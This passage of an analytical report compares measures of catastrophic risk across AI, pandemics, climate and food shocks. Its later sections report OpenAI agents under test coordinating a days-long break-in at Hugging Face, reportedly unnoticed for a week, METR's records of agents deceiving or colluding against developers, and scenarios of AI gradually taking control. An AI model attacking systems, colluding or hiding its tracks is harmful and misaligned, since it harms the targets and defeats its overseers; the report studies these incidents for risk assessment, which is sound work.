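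A programme can pass an American cost-benefit test without being the best way to save lives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million people worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, more than ten times the top of GiveWell's range for health charities. But this average may hide large differences. Nearly all of the money is for biological defences. AI makes up over half of the estimated risk but gets at most $10 billion, about 3 percent of the itemised costs. If the AI work accounted for half of the risk reduction, it would save lives at $4,000 each, about as cheaply as the health charities.

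Shulman and Thornley also explain why a government should not set its budget by the chance of existential catastrophe, with full weight for future people. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation. A government that would pay $7 million to save each life would spend $70 trillion on that reduction, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year. Voters would not accept the taxes or the cuts to pensions and medical care needed to fund even a small part of this.

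Shulman and Thornley claim that their policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as one designed for that purpose. The best projects already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and once a government has funded those, the remaining projects have less risk left to reduce. This seems plausible for AI and pandemics. Refuges are the main exception, since they do little for people alive today. To fund them, Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. If the average American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

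They discuss climate change mostly as a case for cooperation. Replacing fossil fuels may be worthwhile for a group of countries acting together, even if it would cost any one country more than it gains. They add that climate change makes other catastrophes more likely, so an agreement to replace fossil fuels would also lower existential risk.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) builds on the pair's earlier finding that decisions about separate catastrophes depend on one another, so simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a government considers many dangers at once. Paying to prevent the first few disasters leaves people poorer, so each further dollar is harder to give up. A project that passes a cost-benefit test on its own may therefore fail it once others are under way. This hardly matters for a list of projects that costs $40 billion a year in an economy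 as large as America's, but it would matter more if the government also wanted to replace its whole energy system within a decade.

### Food without sunlight, compared with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on AI safety with spending on resilient foods, which people could produce in large amounts if sunlight were blocked or harvests failed. These include mushrooms grown on wood, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Smoke from a nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year's food. The same foods would help if extreme weather ruined harvests on several continents at once, so they are also a defence against climate change.

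The comparison uses a graded measure of the long-run future, the share of humanity's potential that a dollar preserves. It relies on two sets of inputs. Denkenberger chose one, using a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Sandberg chose the other. They differed greatly on how much damage would last:

| Input (average) | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the long-run future lost in a full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
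| Share lost after a 10 percent shortfall in world food | 13% | 0.03% |
| Yearly chance of such a shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of the loss from nuclear war that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |

For AI safety, both versions assume that about 500 researchers will be working on the problem when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert another 3 percent of the bad outcomes. The first of those extra researchers does about 1.4 times as much as the average one, and recruiting one person today eventually brings in 2.3. One more researcher therefore removes about

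(0.03 / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.0002

of the risk from AI, or one part in 5,000, at a cost of $6 million over a career.

On these inputs, the first dollars spent on resilient foods each do 100 to 400 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. Once spending on foods reaches $100 million, the next dollar does about four to six times as much good. Denkenberger and colleagues put the probability that foods are still the better purchase at that point at 84 percent in the survey version and 93 percent in Sandberg's version.

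Much of this advantage comes from how little anyone has spent on resilient foods. The comparison assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. It compares the first $100 million spent on foods with a dollar spent on AI safety after the first $3 billion. Someone could accept the result and still think AI is the greater danger. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion study of disasters that disable electricity and industry, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues give a 50 to 88 percent probability that spending about $40 million on interventions for such disasters would do more good than spending the same money on AI safety, but they think AI safety is more important and should receive more in total.

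The survey is thin evidence, because only 8 of the 32 researchers replied. Four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that promotes resilient foods and ran the survey, and two had co-written the study. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these things probably bias the result in favour of foods. The 42 percent also looks high next to Ord's estimates, which imply that about 2 percent of full-scale nuclear wars would end in an existential catastrophe. If the average loss were 2 percent of the future instead of Sandberg's 7 percent, the hundred-millionth dollar for foods would do about as much good as a dollar for AI safety. The first few million dollars for foods would still do far more good per dollar.

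Both projects have a strong case when measured by present deaths. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that AI safety saves lives at a cost of $16 to $12,000 each. For resilient foods, they cite $0.20 to $400 per life, counting only the milder food shortages. I would not rely on these ranges to choose between the two, because they are so wide and their low ends are so low. But even the high figure for resilient foods is below GiveWell's range for health charities.

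### Putting every cause on one scale

Climate work is missing from most such comparisons. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, launched a fund that divides donations among causes using an explicit model. The model covers eight funds, for global health, lead poisoning, farm animals, nuclear weapons, AI safety and biosecurity, but doesn't yet include one for climate change. At the time of the launch, the organisation was about to finish a study comparing climate projects with health projects, which should allow it to add one.

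The model first estimates what each fund achieves per dollar in six future periods, the last beginning 500 years from now. It does this under eight attitudes to risk, from simple expected value to strong caution about doing harm. It then scores the results under several "worldviews", each of which sets the value of an animal's suffering relative to a human's, how much later benefits count, and how much risk is acceptable. Finally, it divides an imagined $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that has just received money, to allow for diminishing returns. The recommended split is an average over nine ways of combining the worldviews.

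If one donor ranks dangers by the risk of extinction they pose and another counts deaths this century, they would enter different worldviews into such a model and could see exactly where their recommendations diverged. But the model measures work on catastrophes by expected years of life saved, so it doesn't score the chance of extinction separately. It gives extinction extra weight only through the value placed on later periods.

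The model also makes an unusual adjustment for AI. Under a worldview with a 10 percent chance that AI soon causes a catastrophe, it lowers the score of every fund that works on something else by 10 percent, because the catastrophe might wipe out those funds' benefits. An adjustment of that size matters only when two funds have nearly equal scores. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a broader effect of this kind. The more likely extinction is, the less people gain from any long-term investment, including investments in preventing extinction.

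An earlier model, which Rethink Priorities published in 2023, counted the distant future in full, and work on existential risk came out far ahead of everything else in expected value. But nearly all of that value came from rare cases in which humanity survived for a very long time and spread quickly through space. Because some projects might accidentally increase the danger, a project's average could be positive in one run of 150,000 random samples and negative in the next. The average stabilized only after billions of samples.

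Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion future lives and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is a million lives. A simulation with 150,000 samples would include no successes about 86 percent of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate would be at least 6.7 million. A funder cannot check such an estimate against results either, since the project will almost certainly appear to have failed. Partly for this reason, the 2023 model counted only the first thousand years by default.

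*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) argues from standard models of population growth that even a philanthropist who gives future generations equal weight need not make preventing extinction the top priority.

One reader of the 2026 announcement worried that the research team's backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and that a model with so many subjective inputs would reflect this. Rethink Priorities replied that it knew of no unbiased organisation in effective altruism, itself included, and that it published its assumptions so that critics could challenge them. That is a fair answer, but few donors will have time to challenge the assumptions. The sums are also small so far, with a little over $700,000 distributed in the first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

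### How funders choose in practice

Most funders never make these comparisons. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 only 2 percent of the effort that effective altruists put into setting priorities went to comparing projects across causes. The rest went to the usual two steps of dividing money among broad causes and then looking for the best projects within each. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes many decisions between causes as surprisingly unsystematic.

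For the first step, many of these funders use three criteria: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long chosen its areas this way. The criteria are more than a checklist, because with the right units they multiply:

The harm averted per dollar is the product of three factors: the harm averted per share of the problem solved, the share solved per percentage increase in spending, and the percentage increase in spending per dollar.

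The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Only importance depends on whether the funder uses a threshold or a graded measure. With an extinction threshold, hazard B's importance is zero, so the product of the three factors is zero no matter how neglected B is or how easy it would be to reduce.

Other funders leave the choice between causes to someone else. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has run separate funds for climate change and for global catastrophic risks, so the donor decides between the two. At a climate foundation, the founders made that choice when they wrote its purpose. Its staff may carefully compare a heat pump campaign with a forest project, but they have no reason to compare either with AI safety.

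The published totals for AI safety spending are small and old. Denkenberger and colleagues put it at about $10 million a year. Shulman and Thornley put it at less than $100 million a year and cite, for comparison, about $3 billion of American government spending on biosecurity in 2019. Current spending on AI safety is probably well above both estimates. Worldwide investment in clean energy and other climate measures is around $2 trillion a year, but most of it pays for power stations, cars and buildings that their owners also want for other reasons. The ratio of the two totals is therefore a poor guide to what another dollar would do. A funder needs to know what the next project on each list costs and achieves.

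### Whether attention to one danger crowds out another

Leah Stokes complained that AI was taking everyone's attention away from climate change. Critics of AI extinction warnings similarly complain that the warnings distract people from other AI harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the second complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

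The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

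As intended, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The main exception was in the second experiment, where the rating for the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11, and the published figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In every group of that experiment, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

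*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, overgeneralizes when it takes the results as support for a rule that concern about one danger seldom displaces concern about another. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and they compared AI's harms only with one another. Months of news coverage might have a different effect, and concern about AI might still displace concern about climate change. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

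The experiments also cannot show what happens to budgets. A person can become more worried about AI without becoming less worried about heat waves, but a foundation that spends another $2 million of a fixed budget on AI safety has $2 million less for everything else. Fear of AI could still bring in donors who would not have given to climate work, which would increase total giving. Researchers could check whether foundations cut their climate grants after they started funding AI safety, compared with similar foundations that did not fund it.

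Extinction warnings may not raise much money or political support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on them have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. An organisation that chooses its projects by their effect on extinction might therefore raise more money for them by talking about harms that score zero on its own measure.

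## What each measure leaves out

On August 26, 2026, an avalanche of ice and rock near the Nepal-Tibet border set off floods that devastated towns and villages downstream. By mid-September, Nepal and China had confirmed 1,446 deaths, and at least 6,669 people were still missing, according to Lidovky.cz's *Skok o tisíc za jediný den. Nepál zvýšil počet pohřešovaných po povodních* (2026). Nepal's government partly blames rising temperatures. Leah Stokes cited the disaster in her complaint about the attention paid to AI. That month, even Bhattacharya and Bera's climate newsletter opened by remarking how much of the world's conversation was about AI.

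### Disasters that humanity survives

The floods score zero on an extinction threshold, and so would a flood that killed a thousand times as many people. *Calamity Theory*, a critical book on existential risk, criticizes Bostrom's definition on similar grounds in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*. The omission also affects AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that flawed and fairly unintelligent AI in an automatic nuclear strike system could accidentally kill millions of people.

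An analyst can supply what a single measure leaves out by publishing expected deaths beside the chance of extinction, or by publishing the whole exceedance curve, provided that the scale separates the death of half of humanity from extinction. The actuaries' matrix puts both in the same category.

Even someone who counted every death equally would give a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction ten times as much weight as the floods in Nepal, which killed about 8,100 people if everyone missing died. Counting deaths would therefore raise the floods' ranking less than Stokes might hope. Stokes's complaint must rest on something besides the measure, such as the fact that the floods happened while the extinction is a guess.

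Neither measure records who dies. *1.6M affected, 1,050 killed by devastating flash floods in Nepal* (Latif, 2026) reports that the UN's agency for women found the floods hit women and girls disproportionately, especially those who were poor, pregnant or disabled. One local group said that many of the people it would normally support had drowned because they could not run to higher ground. Nepal also emits little greenhouse gas. This kind of unfairness is why Arjun Narsing KC, a senior Nepali politician, has demanded compensation for countries like his (ETV Bharat, *Over 30,000 People Affected By Flash Floods In Nepal*, 2026).

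Governments can repair part of this by breaking the toll down by sex, income and country. Economists can also weight losses by income:

weight = (average income / victim's income)^η,

where η, as in the discount rate, is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 1, a $100 loss to someone with a tenth of the average income counts as $1,000. Applied to the EPA's values for a human life, which fall in proportion to income, this weight would make all deaths count equally again. But no weight based on income can show that the victims did little to cause the warming. That is a claim about responsibility, and it needs a separate record of who emitted what.

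### Losing control without dying

People could also lose control of their civilisation without anyone dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen even if no AI rebelled and AI improved only in small steps.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work, and they think this dependence matters more than it appears to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to spend on it.

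Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to competitors that don't. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that will soon disappear, so employers turn to AI even sooner. As people lose their wages, companies earn less by making what people want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less need to keep its citizens content. AI systems could also keep spreading an ideology that had no human followers left, whereas in the past an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

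Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but the companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as they are now, or become richer, while AI systems make a growing share of decisions and control a growing share of resources. This would not show up in a death count, and GDP would be strong. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from job losses to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. Deaths would start to rise only once people could not afford necessities, and by then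 they might have too little influence left to change course. Wages may also be a poor warning, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and of Kasirzadeh's accumulative one, points out that both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending because AI development depends on working power grids, chip factories and customers, and a society whose people were losing their incomes might not sustain all of them.

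In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave another reason for doubt, though they were writing about a different danger, a rogue superintelligence. AI depends on people for energy, raw materials and chips. Replacing all of this human labour would take a long time, and they regard each major step as a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those people face the same pressure to compete as everyone else. A country that paused might fall behind one that did not. The checkpoints are therefore much more useful if governments can act together, and less useful the later they come.

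People might also keep their influence by owning things. Pensioners do little paid work, yet companies compete for their business and politicians for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, but they don't think this would guarantee people control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and a state that no longer needed its citizens could change the rules. We can only guess how likely that is, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for any part of the process.

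An existential threshold includes a loss of human influence to AI if the loss is permanent, but an extinction threshold and a death count both leave it out. A second number for human influence could partly fill this gap. Statisticians already track the share of income that goes to workers, and they could add the share of investment decisions that people still make. But workers' share of income can be low while people remain firmly in control, if they own the machines and can vote. No known method shows whether a loss of influence has become permanent, as it must to be an existential catastrophe.

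### Dictatorship, injury and other species

A count of deaths would also barely reflect a lasting dictatorship if the regime killed few people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even autocrats have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They say the need for educated citizens and the rule of law helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after about two generations. A ruler with automated factories and an automated army would not face that pressure.

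One could multiply the number of people living under such a regime by the number of years it lasts and by how much worse it makes each year. This works reasonably well as a second number for past regimes. For a new one, nobody can tell in a dictatorship's tenth year whether it will last for thirty years or ten thousand. The two-axis scales in the earlier section on grading the future have room for an estimate of duration but do not provide one.

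Displacement is easier to count. The 2022 floods in Pakistan killed about 1,700 people and drove around 8 million from their homes. The floods in Nepal killed almost five times as many people, assuming that the missing died, but Pakistan's affected far more, about 33 million. Counting people affected therefore reverses the ranking by deaths, though the number for Nepal is uncertain. Latif gives 1.6 million, citing a government report, while a report that the disaster agency presented three days later gave 32,933. The two reports presumably defined "affected" differently. Counts of destroyed structures are more reliable. The later report lists four health centres, 37 road bridges and 68 footbridges, although the full assessment was not yet complete.

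For illness and injury, a better unit already exists. Health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year, which adds the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, with each year of illness multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a flood kills 1,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years, and leaves a million survivors with an illness that lasts a year and has a weight of 0.1. The total is

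1,000 × 40 + 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 140,000 years.

Deaths make up less than a third of the total health burden. The weights for nonfatal harm come from surveys in which people compare states of health. Reasonable people disagree about these weights, but any plausible weight is better than the zero implied by a death count.

The measures so far that count only human losses give no weight to other species. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent that lived on one low island off northern Australia, is probably the first mammal that human-caused climate change drove to extinction, as rising seas flooded its habitat. Ecologists can report the number of species lost separately, but adding it to human deaths requires an exchange rate, and there is no agreed method for choosing one. Someone who values species for their own sake would set that rate very differently from someone who cares about the suffering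 of individual animals, since the last melomys may have suffered no more than any other rodent.

### Deaths with more than one cause

The Lancet Countdown's figure of 369,900 deaths a year from climate change covers only heat, so it leaves out deaths from famines like the one in Somalia in 2011. The total of 27 million deaths by 2100 depends on that figure and leaves them out too. In Somalia, a drought came on top of a long civil war, and the armed group that controlled much of the south kept out many aid agencies. The famine that followed killed about 260,000 people. Doctors who recorded the deaths at all would usually have listed the cause as measles, diarrhoea or malnutrition.

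Counting the famine's deaths correctly is harder than including them. Suppose, for illustration, that the drought alone would have killed 20,000 people, the war alone would have killed 30,000, and nobody would have died if neither had happened. Then 230,000 fewer people would have died without the drought, and 240,000 fewer without the war. Each figure is a fair count of the deaths due to that cause, but together they come to 470,000, far more than the 260,000 who died.

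Game theorists have a way to split such a total, called the Shapley value. It takes the deaths each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes last, and averages them:

drought: (20,000 + 230,000) / 2 = 125,000

war: (30,000 + 240,000) / 2 = 135,000.

These shares add up to 260,000. Only part of the drought's share would count toward climate change, because droughts also happened before the planet warmed. The same method would apply to a war that AI helped to start.

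The solution is therefore to add a second number, but which one depends on how it will be used. A ranking that adds up many hazards needs shares like these to avoid counting anyone twice. A government deciding whether to prevent the drought or the war needs the larger figures, since they show how many lives each action would save. Both require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and for most famines nobody has a good one. Researchers can survey survivors to find out how many people died in Somalia, but not how many would have died if it had rained.

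### Accidents that almost happened

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, says in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated an attack lasting several days. Nobody died, so neither a threshold nor a graded measure of deaths would count the incident.

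The Hugging Face attack changed some people's estimate of the danger from AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She felt that, compared with known incidents six months earlier, it was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This figure describes how close the incident came to a takeover, not how likely a takeover is, since an AI could get halfway many times and never complete one.

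Suppose an analyst puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 percent, and thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. The new estimate is

(0.01 × 3) / (0.01 × 3 + 0.99) ≈ 2.9 percent,

so expected deaths rise from 82 million to about 240 million because of an event that killed nobody. A sceptic who thinks the incident equally likely in both worlds, perhaps because OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards, would leave the estimate at 1 percent. Most of the disagreement is about that factor of three, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate it.

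Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, because reactors very rarely melt down. They use the fact that a meltdown requires several failures in a row:

rate of accidents = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes an accident.

A precursor is a failure that could have led to something worse. If one kind happens once every ten years and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in a meltdown, it should cause about one meltdown every 10,000 years. Engineers can count the precursors and use a model of the nuclear plant to estimate the chance that one ends in a meltdown.

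An American review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its programme afterwards, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Plant operators report failures, and analysts add them to a computer model of the plant to calculate how likely damage to the reactor's core was, given each failure. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a failed component usually counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million, and any event that reaches one in 1,000 goes into a report to Congress. The latest event on the 2024 list of these most serious cases is from 2002, when cracks and other damage were found at the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, along with other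 faults. The analysts put the added risk of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

A simple count of near-misses hides how much they differ in risk. In 2024, nuclear plant operators filed 165 reports, and analysts found ten accident precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that analysts found 74 precursors over ten years, and that two of them carried about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of the two was about 67 times as dangerous as each of the others.

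Aviation relies more on reporting. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety problems, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes. American investigators also require reports of certain events even if nobody is harmed, such as a pilot becoming too ill to fly, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

Reports do not prevent accidents if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years. In 85 of those cases, or about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically (Michigan Public, 2025). If one in a thousand such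 encounters ended in a collision, the airport could expect a collision about every 40 years. If one in a hundred did, it could expect one about every four years. The head of the investigating board, the NTSB, told FlightGlobal that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the aviation regulator could have used at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* criticises the regulator for not analysing the data properly or acting in time.

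METR has proposed a similar system for AI, in which companies would log incidents where agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would record which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, whether they would have gone further, and what in their training caused the behaviour. METR had documented 44 such incidents by May 2026. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) expect incidents to increase as companies use more agents.

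For AI, no one has a reliable estimate of the second factor in the formula, the chance that an incident leads to extinction. If that chance was 1 in 100,000 for each of the 44 incidents, their combined risk was about 0.04 percent, which would put AI well below heat on expected deaths. If it was 1 in 1,000, the combined risk was about 4 percent, which would put AI well above heat. Engineers know the failure rates of a reactor's pumps and valves, but no one has a tested model of what happens after an AI escapes its developer's control. Companies may also fail to notice the precursors. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and Cotra warns that future agents could hide their tracks better. For now, the practical remedy is to record incidents and grade them by how many further safeguards would have had to fail, without treating the grade as a probability.

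A precursor analysis for climate change could start with food. In 2010 heat and drought ruined about a third of Russia's grain harvest, and the government banned exports. Prices rose, but other countries had enough grain to prevent a worldwide famine. An analyst could estimate how likely it was that another large exporter's harvest would have failed that year, how many governments would then have banned exports, and how many people would have gone hungry. Analysts could keep similar records of dams that nearly overflowed and power grids that nearly failed in a heat wave. Crop and trade models can already produce some of these estimates, so the chance that a precursor leads to catastrophe is better understood for climate change than for AI. The results would give researchers some evidence about the chance that severe warming kills a tenth of humanity, but they would have to adjust it for a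 hotter world. Both the number of failed harvests and the chance that one leads to famine could be much higher at 3°C of warming than they were in 2010.
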